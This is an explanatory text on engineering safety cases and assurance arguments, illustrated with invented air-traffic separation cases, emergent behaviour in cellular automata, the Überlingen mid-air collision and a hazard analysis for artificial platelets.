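| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, which may be true or false | Crews begin to turn within 6 seconds of an instruction. |
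| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the lower goals support the one above | Argue over each cause of lost separation. |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report on the simulator trials |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, a document or a limit of scope | The list of aircraft types allowed in the airspace |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author leaves unsupported | No crew deliberately ignores an instruction. |
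| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Why the author chose this claim or strategy | The regulator accepts arguments by cause. |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | A claim that the author has deliberately not developed | A third aircraft rarely forces a crew to turn back. |

Arrows with solid heads point from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to its context, assumptions and justifications. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, whereas a justification applies only to one element. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then help support itself.

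A solution does not state what its evidence shows. A trial report, for example, might show that crews respond quickly, or only that twenty crews did so on one afternoon in good weather. SCSC therefore recommends stating exactly what the evidence shows in a goal directly above each solution.

GSN's elements correspond roughly to Toulmin's. Goals are claims, solutions refer to data, and strategies and justifications largely fill the roles of warrants and backing. Qualifiers appear in the wording, as in "acceptably". GSN had no notation for rebuttals until the third version of the standard in 2021, which added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for an element that a challenge has defeated.

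Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) uses fewer symbols. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that can be true or false, an argument as a description of how the author supports the claim, and evidence as a reference to something like a reliability report. The author can omit the argument where readers will find the step obvious. Definitions and scope go into the text of the claim.

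*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) summarises five standard steps for building arguments in CAE. An author can divide a claim into parts, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, make it more precise, calculate or prove it, or support it directly with evidence. The two notations are similar enough that Wei, Kelly and Dai could provide translations from both into a common format for software tools.

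### Arguing over all the hazards

Kelly's method for building an argument has six steps, which Hawkins illustrates with a pump that delivers insulin.

1. State the goal. Here it is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. Define its terms. "Adequately safe" means that the engineers have reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, and "routine use" means use according to the user's guide.
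3. Choose a strategy, which in this case is to argue over each hazard.
4. Define any terms in the strategy. "Each hazard" means each entry in the hazard log, the engineers' running list of hazards.
5. Write the goals that the strategy calls for. The log has three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), so there are three new goals. Each goes back to step 1.
6. When a goal is specific enough, cite the evidence for it.

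If the evidence supports less than the goal states, and the engineers cannot find more, SCSC advises them to weaken the goal. They then have to recheck every goal above it, because the weaker goal may no longer support them.

Arguing over all identified hazards is probably the most familiar pattern in safety cases. *Safety Case Patterns* gives it as a sample strategy, and SCSC and Kelly use versions of it for a factory press and a car's brakes. Its weakness is that it covers only identified hazards. In Hawkins's example, operators of earlier pumps had found that some patients were allergic to the materials, but the log omitted this. All three goals could have been true while the pump still harmed those patients.

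The pattern therefore needs a second claim, that the list of hazards is complete. In GSN's introductory example, this is an unsupported assumption. Hawkins makes it a claim and argues for it in two ways. Before the pump enters service, the engineers show that qualified people searched for hazards by a defined and rigorous method, and that others reviewed the result. Once the pump is in use, patients and staff report any new hazards. He keeps the argument about the search separate from the main argument about the hazards, so that details of staff qualifications do not distract readers from the risks.

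Neither argument shows that the list is complete. A careful search can still miss a hazard, and a reporting scheme detects one only after it has appeared. Formal refinement has a similar limit, since engineers can show that a set of obstacles is complete only relative to what they know about the domain.

Patterns can be reused because they have blanks for the system and its hazards. The KAOS catalogue contains proofs that remain valid when engineers fill in the blanks. But a GSN pattern provides only a structure, so each new user has to argue that it suits the system.

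The argument also has to change with the system. Kelly describes a British defence standard that called for three versions of a software safety case: a preliminary one after the requirements review, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before use. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* uses GSN's explicit links to trace which parts of an argument a later change affects.

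### How reviewers use defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. There are two main kinds. A rebuttal is a reason to think that a claim is false. If an author claims that a certain failure has never happened, a report of such a failure rebuts the claim. Undercutting leaves open whether the conclusion is true but removes the support for it. In SCSC's example, a car is travelling at 80 mph, so its driver must be breaking the speed limit. The fact that the car is on a private road undercuts this argument. (SCSC also uses the terms differently in another part of the standard, and promises to resolve the inconsistency in the next version.)

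Hawkins asks authors to look for defeaters themselves each time they add a level to the argument. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits a conclusion already reached. When they find a defeater, they can rebut it, change the system or the argument, add an argument that increases confidence in a weak point, add one about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor for the problem.

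For example, users might modify the insulin pump so that it no longer matches the design. The developers rebut this challenge with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. SCSC discusses a similar pump and answers the same challenge partly by citing a lack of tampering reports. This evidence is weaker because patients who alter their pumps may not report it.

Independent reviewers then examine the argument in stages. They check that it really is an argument, that it contains no loops or unsupported claims, and that they can understand it. Only then do they ask whether the premises are strong enough. SCSC suggests several questions for this stage:

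- Does the evidence cover the whole claim, or only some of the hazards?
- Do two supposedly separate pieces of evidence depend on the same flawed model?
- Does the evidence bear directly on the system, or only on how engineers developed it?
- Is the evidence about this version of the system or an earlier one?
- Would a small change in the results overturn the conclusion?

Finally, they check that the evidence exists, that it supports what the author cites it for, and that competent people produced it.

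The top goal may still be adequately supported after a defeater succeeds. If three lines of argument support a goal and one fails, reviewers may decide that the other two are enough, though the case is now weaker. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement. Challenges also stop being useful at some point, because someone can always imagine another circumstance in which an inductive argument would fail. Reviewers who insist on excluding every such circumstance are asking for a deductive proof.

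### The two aircraft again

The tree below shows an argument that separation is safe in Sector A. The airspace, trials and records are all invented. Lines in square brackets are contexts, assumptions and justifications, and "Sn" marks a solution.

```
G1  Converging aircraft in Sector A come within 1,000 m of each other
    no more often than the agreed rate.
    [C1  Sector A's boundaries, radar and permitted aircraft]
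    [C2  The agreed rate, from the sector's safety requirements]
 |
 S1  Argue over each identified cause of lost separation.
     [C3  The hazard log, with a limit on how often each cause may occur]
     [A1  No crew deliberately ignores an instruction.]
     [J1  The limits add up to no more than the agreed rate.]
  |
  +-- G2  Late radar readings stay within their limit.
  |       +-- Sn1   Radar test report
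  +-- G3  Missing or late alerts stay within their limit.
  |       +-- Sn2   Test results for the alerting program
  +-- G4  Late instructions stay within their limit.
  |       +-- Sn3   Simulator trials with controllers
  +-- G5  Late turns by crews stay within their limit.
  |       +-- Sn4   Simulator trials with crews
  |       +-- Sn5   Pilot training records
  +-- G6  Turns that take effect too slowly stay within their limit.
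  |       +-- Sn6   Flight trials of each aircraft type
  +-- G7  Early returns to a converging course stay within their limit.
  |       +-- G7.1  Returns through misunderstanding are rare enough.
  |       |         +-- Sn7   Incident records
  |       +-- G7.2  Returns forced by a third aircraft are rare enough.
  |                 (undeveloped)
  +-- G8  Closing speeds above 250 m/s stay within their limit.
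  |       +-- Sn8   Recordings of past traffic
  +-- G9  The hazard log lists every credible cause.
          +-- Sn9   Record of the hazard analysis
          +-- Sn10  Incident records from similar sectors
```

The goal in the proof was that the aircraft always stay at least 1,000 m apart. The top goal here allows them to come closer than that, but no more often than an agreed rate. J1 adds the limits together, which is cautious because the total is too high if two causes sometimes occur in the same incident.

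Most of the lower goals concern statements that the proof took as premises.

| Premise in the proof | Evidence in the safety case | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: an alert appears within 6 seconds. | Radar tests and program tests | Did the radar tests include heavy rain? |
| Respond: an aircraft begins to turn within 10 seconds. | Simulator trials and training records | Were the crews expecting an instruction? |
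| Take effect: the courses are clear within 20 seconds. | Flight trials | Did ordinary pilots fly the aircraft, fully loaded? |
| Hold: the courses stay clear. | Incident records, and nothing yet on third aircraft | Do crews report every early return? |
| Speed: the distance falls by at most 250 m each second. | Recordings of past traffic | Will faster aircraft use the sector next year? |
| Start: the aircraft are more than 10,000 m apart at first. | None | What about aircraft that take off inside the sector? |

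The engineers don't need trials for the other two premises. Geometry follows from the definition of non-converging courses, and they can drop Entry by declaring a conflict at 10,250 m.

The question about Start is serious because an aircraft that takes off inside the sector might first appear on radar 6,000 m from another, too close for the 36-second sequence to work. This cause is not in the log, so it rebuts G9, just as the allergic reactions rebutted the claim about the pump. The engineers would have to add the cause to the log and a goal to the tree, and probably change the departure procedure.

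The question about the simulator trials undercuts G5. Crews who know they are in a trial may respond faster than crews six hours into a flight. G5 might still be true, but the engineers need other evidence, such as response times from ordinary flights. A reviewer might also notice that Sn8 relies on the radar tested in Sn1. If that radar underestimates speed, both G2 and G8 are in doubt.

### Justified confidence

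If the tree passes review, the result is a reasoned judgement that Sector A is safe enough for the traffic described in C1. Stroud quotes the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The confidence applies only to the stated use, so if the sector starts accepting faster aircraft, the engineers have to argue the case again.

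Authorities differ on how strict the reasoning should be. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an argument is valid only if the truth of all its premises implies the truth of its conclusion. SCSC describes safety arguments as generally inductive, so that true premises make the conclusion only probable. The difference is smaller than it looks, because an author can make the step from the simulator trials to G5 deductive by adding the premise that crews respond as quickly in flight as they did in the trials. Somebody still has to judge whether that premise is true, but a reviewer may notice the doubt more easily in a stated premise than in the step. Assurance 2.0, a newer form of CAE by Bloomfield and John Rushby, calls for authors to close gaps in this way.

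Researchers have proposed ways to quantify confidence, but SCSC leaves readers to decide how strongly they believe the top goal.

### Why regulators ask for arguments

Until the mid-1970s, British workplace safety law consisted of many specific rules, which Parliament and ministries had added in response to events over about 200 years. According to Stroud, legislation struggled to keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead set a goal of safety without specifying how employers should achieve it. Employers then needed some way to show that they had achieved it.

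Two disasters in 1988 helped spread the use of safety cases. A fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and trains collided near Clapham Junction in London. Kelly notes that the industries involved already had safety standards and knew about safety. But the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly.

Kelly treats a prescriptive rule as a safety argument that somebody else has already made. When a code specifies the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall, for example, its writers have reasoned about steel and pressure for everyone who uses it. This saves effort as long as their reasoning fits the vessel. It may not fit an unusual design, and an operator could then comply with the code and still run a dangerous plant. A regulator that asks for a safety case returns the responsibility to the operator, who usually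 knows the plant best. But the regulator then needs staff who can judge an argument, which is harder than checking a wall's thickness.

Safety cases still cover compliance with rules. Kelly's outline argument for a car's brakes has three parts: the engineers have dealt with the hazards, the brakes comply with the relevant laws and standards, and they are safer than existing brakes.

In May 2026, Stroud reported that most regulated sectors in Britain use safety cases. The legal force of safety cases varies, and some of the standards Hawkins cited in 2025 bind a company only through a contract or a regulator's decision.

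- **Offshore oil and gas:** Operators must submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Nuclear:** The conditions of a British site licence require the operator to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes guidance on what they should contain.
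- **Defence:** The Ministry of Defence has a safety management standard, Defence Standard 00-056, and its own procedure for safety cases. Suppliers usually meet the standard through their contracts.
- **Rail:** The European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case for electronic signalling systems. For train and track operators, Britain replaced its railway safety case regulations in 2006 with a system of safety certificates and authorisations.
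- **Road vehicles:** ISO 26262 calls for a safety case covering faults in a vehicle's electronics. An automated car can also crash with no fault in any component, and UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case that covers the whole product.
- **High-rise housing:** After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, Britain introduced what Stroud describes as effectively a safety case for higher-risk residential buildings.

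The British nuclear industry uses independent arguments for software and other complex technology. One part of the case, "production excellence", assesses how well the manufacturer developed the product and makes up for any shortfalls. The other, "independent confidence building", relies on tests and analysis by people independent of the manufacturer. Engineers cannot count the same use of a technique towards both.

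## Why emergent behaviour is said to defeat refinement

The safety case for Sector A left one goal undeveloped: that a third aircraft rarely forces a crew to turn back. The proof about two aircraft has the same gap. When three or more crews react to one another, the traffic can behave in ways that nobody specified for any single crew, and some researchers conclude that refinement cannot cope with such systems. Polack and Stepney (2005) state this view most plainly in their position paper *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine*. They expect engineers of emergent systems to ultimately need probability and argument as well as step-by-step development.

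### What classical refinement requires

Polack and Stepney are writing about classical refinement, not the refinement of goals in KAOS. In classical refinement, engineers replace an abstract program with a more concrete one and prove that the concrete program produces only results that the abstract one allows.

Suppose an abstract program keeps a set of the aircraft in a sector, and a concrete program stores the same aircraft as a list in order of arrival. Engineers link the two with a retrieve relation, a rule that states which abstract state each concrete state represents. Here the rule is that the set contains exactly the aircraft on the list. If R(a, c) means that the abstract state a and the concrete state c are linked, the engineers have to prove three things:

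- Start: the two programs begin in linked states. An empty list represents an empty set.
- Operations: whenever R(a, c) holds and a concrete operation changes c to c′, the matching abstract operation can change a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds. Adding an aircraft to the end of the list matches adding it to the set.
- Output: linked states give the same output. Both programs put the same aircraft on the controller's screen.

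The engineers examine only one operation at a time, but because every operation preserves the link, the result covers every sequence of operations. Stepney had already used this method to help prove the design of Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card.

### Gliders and cells

Polack and Stepney's example of emergence comes from a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together at each time step according to the states of their neighbours. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Five cells in the right arrangement, known as a glider, reproduce their own shape one square down and one to the right every four steps:

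```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
. # . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .
. . # .  # . # .  . . # .  . # . .  . . # .
# # # .  . # # .  # . # .  . . # #  . . . #
. . . .  . # . .  . # # .  . # # .  . # # #
```

Polack and Stepney specify a system of gliders, which are small repeated patterns that must pass across a region. When two gliders meet, a single glider must continue in the direction of one of them. The specification describes motion, but the cells of a cellular automaton, they write, "quite definitely do not move", and the rule for each cell covers only states and updates.

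They conclude that the abstract operation "move" has no concrete counterpart, so no simple retrieve relation can link the two descriptions. The only concrete operation is the update, which every cell performs at every step whether or not it is part of a glider. The smallest box around the glider doesn't even move at every step. It moves down in the first step and right in the third, and stays where it is in the second and fourth.

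This rules out matching one abstract operation to one concrete operation, but it does not make gliders impossible to express in terms of cells. Let Glider(x, y) mean that the three-by-three box whose top left corner is in column x and row y contains the pattern at step 0. Let Free(x, y) mean that all other cells within five squares of the box are off. Then, counting rows downwards:

Glider(x, y) ∧ Free(x, y) ⇒ ○○○○ Glider(x + 1, y + 1)

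This is a temporal-logic statement about cells, and a computer can prove it by applying the update rule four times to one pattern. Cells further away don't affect the result, because a change spreads by at most one square per step. Polack and Stepney note that engineers leave timing out of specifications written in Z, a common language for classical refinement. This definition needs timing, and KAOS's logic includes it.

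*Engineering Emergence*, a later paper by Stepney, Polack and Turner from the same group, makes the more limited claim that classical refinement fails when the concepts in the two descriptions are sufficiently distinct. It also classes Mondex's money transfers as weakly emergent, since each purse only exchanges messages and adjusts its own balance. By this classification, the transfers are an emergent property that engineers did refine.

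### Where to start and what to observe

Classical programs usually start with empty sets and zeros, but an empty grid stays empty. A developer can guarantee a glider only by placing one on the grid with enough free space ahead of it. Polack and Stepney call this "rigging", and point out that neither the glider specification nor the cell rule gives a way to find the right starting pattern. The search gets harder as the requirement becomes more exact. Simulated birds that follow simple rules may flock from any starting state, but only certain starting states produce a flock of a particular size, direction and speed.

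Output is also a problem, because a classical program stops and returns a result, whereas an automaton generally keeps running, and one snapshot of the grid does not show whether anything is moving. Polack and Stepney therefore propose monitors that observe an area over time. One recognises gliders, another detects two gliders converging, and another checks that a single glider leaves the collision in a permitted direction. They suspect such monitors will be difficult to specify.

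A developer who wants gliders needs to find only one start that works, but the safety goal of keeping aircraft apart must be met from every permitted start. Someone must specify the permitted starts and prevent any others, such as a take-off inside Sector A, but need not discover a clever starting pattern. Observation is easier for aircraft than for gliders, because a single state can show that two aircraft are too close.

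### What counts as emergent

Whether emergent properties can be refined depends partly on what "emergent" means. Polack and Stepney's definition requires a fundamental gap between the language describing the parts and the language describing the whole. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a similar definition in 1999, but theirs also required the link between the two to be non-obvious, so that the observer is surprised. Stepney and colleagues reject surprise as a criterion because a glider would then be emergent only the first time someone saw it. *Neutral Emergence* (Weeks, Stepney and Polack, 2007) adds that surprise is subjective and "wears out with repetition".

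Ferris, in *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, rejects surprise as a criterion for emergence for similar reasons. He counts a characteristic as emergent if it arises from assembling a system and nobody can observe it in any element alone. This definition covers the intended function of almost everything engineers build.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, is more sceptical. He argues in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that weak emergence reflects ignorance, and that qualities are emergent only until someone learns how to explain them from the parts. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until a modeller adds the rule that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake.

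| Definition | Is a glider emergent? | Is the separation of two aircraft emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald and colleagues: two languages, and surprise | Yes, to a newcomer | No |
| Stepney and colleagues: two languages | Yes | Weakly, as distance belongs to neither aircraft alone |
| Ferris: absent from every element alone | Yes | Yes |
| Rushby: not yet explained from the parts | No longer | No |

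The title of Polack and Stepney's paper is false as a general statement under Ferris's definition, because the proof about two aircraft refined an emergent property. Under Rushby's, it is almost true by definition, because engineers can hardly prove a property they cannot explain. Under Stepney and colleagues' definition, whether it is true depends on how much the two languages differ.

Nancy Leveson makes a different kind of claim, that safety emerges from a whole system and its surroundings. For example, an engineer cannot say whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in and how people operate it. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which people and devices must enforce limits on how the parts behave together. This is a strong objection to checking parts one at a time, but not to proof itself, because a proof can cover the whole system. The proof about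 two aircraft included the radar, the alerting program, the controller and both crews.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that a hazard is emergent, and therefore beyond proof, may mean any of these:

- Nobody wrote the dangerous property down.
- Nobody can express the property in the language used for the parts.
- The parts act independently, and their owners change them without a common plan.

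Rushby describes failures caused by an unanticipated requirement. A team verifies properties P, Q and R, and the system then fails because it violates a property S that nobody considered. They would have found the fault if they had tried to verify S. But a safety case that argues over a list of hazards has the same weakness, as the allergic reactions to the insulin pump showed. The remedy in both approaches is a better search for hazards.

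Gaps in language are common, and engineers can often bridge them. Rushby reports Black and Koopman's remark that "collision" has no meaning for a car's brakes. In the two-aircraft example, the radar reading bridged a similar gap between the true distance and what the alerting program could monitor. Such a gap matters more when nobody knows how to define the behaviour of the whole in terms of the parts. This may be true of a stable ecosystem, which people can rarely build just by putting the species together.

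Independent ownership is a problem even when the engineers have written the right property and proved it correctly, because a later change can make a premise of the proof false, and in a system of systems it may be nobody's job to notice. Some changes leave the proof intact, since a premise can allow a range of behaviour. The two-aircraft proof, for instance, covers every closing speed up to 250 m/s. Weeks and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that formally proved systems guarantee no level of performance after even the smallest change. One response to the ownership problem is a safety policy, a set of rules that bounds how independent agents may behave.

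Rushby also describes a failure that none of the three claims quite covers, which he calls an unanticipated interaction. Engineers show that components A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q, but they overlook some behaviour of C that affects how A and B interact. As a result, the three components together do not deliver P. In his notation, A||B ⊢ P and A||C ⊢ Q, but A||B||C ⊬ P. This can happen even when the property is written in a suitable language and no component changes.

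### Three aircraft on converging courses

When two aircraft converge at about the same height, the rules of the air usually require the one that has the other on its right to give way. The international rules also require the aircraft with right of way to keep its heading and speed.

NASA researchers have found that even the two-aircraft rule must be formalised with care. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Air Traffic Priority Rules*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Maddalon first translated the American rules in a way that seemed reasonable, and proved that both aircraft could then have priority at once. This can happen after one has crossed the other's path, when each may be on the other's right. They fixed the translation by considering which aircraft was on the right before the crossing. Carreño, Moscato and colleagues chose a different fix in *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules*.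 Once one aircraft has crossed the other's path, neither has priority for being on the right. They used a theorem prover to confirm that two aircraft never both have right of way. They also note that the regulations deal only with pairs of aircraft.

Now suppose aircraft A, B and C fly towards one point at the same height and speed, from directions 120° apart. B is on A's right, C is on B's right, and A is on C's right.

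| Pair | Must give way | Must hold course |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| B and C | B | C |
| C and A | C | A |

The crew of A have to turn for B and hold their course for C, but they cannot do both. The other two crews have the same problem. Carreño and colleagues' theorem is still true, because the two aircraft in a pair never both have right of way.

The two-aircraft proof also remains valid. To apply it here, engineers would replace the controller's instruction with the right-of-way rule. The premises would include that the aircraft required to give way turns in time and that the other holds its course. For each pair, the premises still entail a distance of at least 1,000 m. But the premises for all three pairs cannot be true together, because the proof for A and B requires A to turn and the proof for C and A requires A to hold its course. If all three crews hold their courses,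 the aircraft meet.

An engineer who put all three aircraft into one model could find the conflict quickly. Let TA mean that A turns, and likewise for B and C. The rules require TA ∧ ¬TB, TB ∧ ¬TC and TC ∧ ¬TA, which contradict one another. However, the engineer has to examine this particular encounter to find the conflict. KAOS's consistency condition would not reveal it, because all the goals can hold on a trace where the three aircraft never meet. As with the reactor's injection signal, the engineer needs a separate search for conflicts.

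The engineer could also use the model to test a repair. If all three crews turn right by the same angle, they pass round one another like cars on a roundabout. If we ignore the time it takes to turn, aircraft that start 10,000 m apart and turn by an angle θ of up to 90° stay at least 10,000 × sin θ metres apart, so a 30° turn keeps them at least 5,000 m apart. The present rule forbids this because it requires each aircraft to hold its course for the one on its left.

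Perfect symmetry is rare, but pairwise rules can also fail in ordinary dense traffic. *Comparison of pair-wise priority-based resolution schemes through fast-time simulation* (Irvine, 2009) simulated aircraft that kept themselves apart over a busy part of Europe, with about three times the traffic of the peak day in 2006. For each pair in conflict, a rule chose one aircraft to find a path clear of all the others within its data-link range. Without avoidance, aircraft lost separation 24,484 times in 24 hours. With the rule, they lost it 30 times at a data-link range of 32 nautical miles and never at 64 or more.

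In further simulations, the other aircraft could turn if the chosen one had no clear path, and failures then occurred only at short ranges. Irvine assumed still air, a perfect data link and aircraft that never strayed from their predicted paths, so the real results would probably be worse. But he found the failures by simulating all the traffic together, and checking pairs of aircraft could not have revealed them.

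### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both aircraft. Rushby lists the accident as an example of emergent misbehaviour. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German federal bureau that investigates aircraft accidents.

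Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and a centre in Zurich was controlling them. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the controller had no visual warning of conflicts, and a fault in the backup telephone system kept drawing his attention to a third aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

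Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew start to descend. TCAS advises them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. |
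| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the advice to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are following TCAS and descending. The controller does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

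BFU found no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned in either aircraft. The immediate causes it identified were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advice. It also blamed the staffing in Zurich and the way aviation had introduced TCAS. The rules issued by international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but elsewhere described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

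The danger came from combining TCAS with the controller's instruction. TCAS would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction would probably also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev descended by about 1,100 feet.

| Tupolev's crew | Boeing's crew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow TCAS and climb | Follow TCAS and descend | The aircraft move apart. |
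| Follow TCAS and climb | Stay level | The aircraft move apart. |
| Follow the controller and descend | Stay level | The aircraft move apart. |
| Follow the controller and descend | Follow TCAS and descend | Both aircraft descend together. |

An engineer with a simple model of the two crews, TCAS and the controller could have examined all four cases. Nobody had overlooked the need to prevent collisions, and heights and rates of descent are enough to describe this one. Überlingen therefore gives little support to the claims about missing properties and gaps in language, and fits Rushby's unanticipated interaction much better. Divided ownership also contributed. A Swiss company ran the control centre, the aircraft were registered in Bahrain and Russia, and neither the Tupolev operator's rules nor the international documents gave clear directions for a crew that received opposite instructions.

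The accident makes it easier to see what belongs in the model. Engineers who had modelled only TCAS and two crews who followed its advice might have proved that the advice was always compatible, as it was on the night of the accident.

### Deriving a design and checking one

Polack and Stepney want to start from a specification of the whole system and work out parts that will reliably produce it. Their argument against using refinement for this is strong. Nothing in the glider specification suggests Conway's rule, or even a grid. They report that developers find emergent systems by accident, by trial and error, or with genetic algorithms, which breed many candidate rules and keep those that come closest to the desired result. They admit that classical refinement also involves guesswork, and that textbook authors adjust their specifications to make the proofs tidy. But guessing is easier in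 classical refinement because the problems are simpler and the language limits the choices.

Polack and Stepney's argument is weaker once somebody has proposed a design. The engineers then have rules for the parts, a statement about the whole and definitions that connect them, and need to check whether any trace the rules permit violates the statement. The four-step proof about the glider is one such check. Polack and Stepney's guidelines would help with this. They advise developers to describe the environment in which the parts interact, such as the grid, separately from the parts and the whole, so that both descriptions can refer to it. They also advise deciding how to detect the emergent behaviour, and think classical refinement might work for some of the links in this structure.

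Checking becomes harder as systems grow. If each of 20 aircraft can either turn or hold its course, there are 190 pairs of aircraft but more than a million combinations of choices, even ignoring timing. Checking also has a theoretical limit. Polack and Stepney note that many cellular automata can carry out any computation, and no procedure can answer every question about the long-term behaviour of such automata on an unlimited grid. Engineers can avoid this limit by bounding the grid or the time, but their results then apply only within those bounds.

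A successful check also does not show that the model matches the world. Stepney and colleagues consider microscopic robots that would act as artificial platelets and stop bleeding. Engineers could verify a simulation of the robots, but this would not assure anyone that real ones were safe in a blood vessel, where physical and chemical effects might interfere. Stepney and colleagues also call for clear, defensible arguments that the robots work in their intended environment, fail harmlessly and cause no unintended emergent effects outside it.

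## How safety arguments are built for systems with emergent behaviour

Anyone who wants to inject artificial platelets into patients will have to show that the platelets are safe in real blood, and a verified simulation cannot show that by itself. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*, by safety engineers Robert Alexander and Tim Kelly and doctor Ruth Alexander-Bown, outlines a safety case that combines simulations with biological theory, animal tests and clinical trials (in *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation*, Stepney, Polack and Welch, 2008). The platelets do not exist, so the results cited in the safety case are placeholders.

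Trials alone would not be enough. If the regulator allows one accident per million uses, the developers would need about three million accident-free uses to be 95% confident of meeting the limit, because a system with exactly that accident rate would have a (1 − 10⁻⁶)³˙⁰⁰⁰˙⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of completing that many without an accident. Theory and simulation can cover many more situations, but they may leave out something that matters in a real patient. A safety case allows engineers to present these kinds of evidence together and explain what each contributes.

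Engineers can also record doubts in a safety case, as undeveloped goals or unanswered challenges, and revise the case later. Alexander and colleagues expect operators to track accidents once a system is in use, and trust this evidence more than any model or earlier test. If accidents turn out to be more common than the safety case claimed, the developer has to reassess the whole system.

They reject formal proof as the standard for a safety case because no formal language comes close to expressing everything a safety case has to cover. A case can still include proofs.

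### Safety policies for independent agents

In a system of systems, engineers first have to decide what each agent should do. In the mid-2000s, Kelly's group at York proposed doing this with a safety policy, which breaks a broad goal, such as avoiding collisions, down into rules for individual agents. The group turned KAOS's refinement tactics into GSN patterns and tried them on the Rules of the Air, the regulations that British pilots follow.

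KAOS's tactics suit this work because they deal with agents that cannot monitor or control everything a goal mentions. The crew of one aircraft, for example, cannot steer another. A simplified policy for two converging aircraft might look like this:

```
P1  Two aircraft converging at about the same height do not collide.
 |
 S1  Argue over each crew, since neither controls both aircraft.
  |
  +-- P2  A crew with the other aircraft on its right gives way.
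  |       [A1  The other aircraft holds its course and speed.]
  +-- P3  A crew with the other aircraft on its left holds course
          and speed.
          [A2  The other aircraft gives way in time.]
```

The York group emphasised assumptions like A1 and A2, which concern the behaviour of other agents. Once these are in the diagram, a reviewer can check which rule makes each one true and whether any other rule could make it false. For two aircraft, P3 supports A1 and P2 supports A2. But if a third aircraft approaches the second from its right, P2 requires the second crew to give way, which makes A1 false for the first crew. The reviewer can therefore find the three-aircraft conflict from the previous section by reading the rules, without modelling that encounter.

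The York group kept much of KAOS. They still split goals according to what agents can monitor and control, and still wanted each split to be complete and consistent, but they gave up proving that it was. The policy above sets no deadline for "gives way" and no distance for "converging", so nobody can prove that P2 and P3 guarantee P1, and reviewers have to judge whether they do.

In return, engineers can write rules for agents whose behaviour they cannot describe precisely. They still need to understand those agents, so the group later proposed modelling a system of systems from three viewpoints. The first covers what each agent can do and how the agents are related. The second traces how an agent's actions affect its surroundings and the other agents. The third records the engineers' assumptions about the environment, much like KAOS's domain properties.

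The group also proposed testing a policy by simulation, which requires engineers to write the rules in a form that simulated agents can follow. This restores some of the lost precision, because a program cannot follow "gives way in time" until someone decides how much time that means. Engineers also have to weigh safety against a system's other purposes, since a policy that kept every aircraft on the ground would prevent collisions but be useless to an airline.

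### The hazards of artificial platelets

Doctors might use artificial platelets after a serious accident, but nobody had built any, so Alexander and colleagues had no established list of accidents to work from. They brainstormed eight accident scenarios and then seven hazards that could lead to them. The table below arranges their results by accident.

| Accident scenario | Hazards that could lead to it |
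|---|---|
| No clot forms. | The immune system destroys the platelets. |
| The clot does not last long enough. | The immune system destroys the platelets, or they wear out too soon. |
| A clot blocks a blood vessel. | The platelets go to the wrong place, or they form an oversized clot. |
| Clots form in many vessels at once. | None identified |
| The patient has an allergic reaction. | None identified |
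| The patient gets an infection. | An infectious agent contaminates the platelets. |
| The platelets damage a membrane, such as the kidney's filter. | The platelets go to the wrong place, or they interact with the membrane in an unexpected way. |
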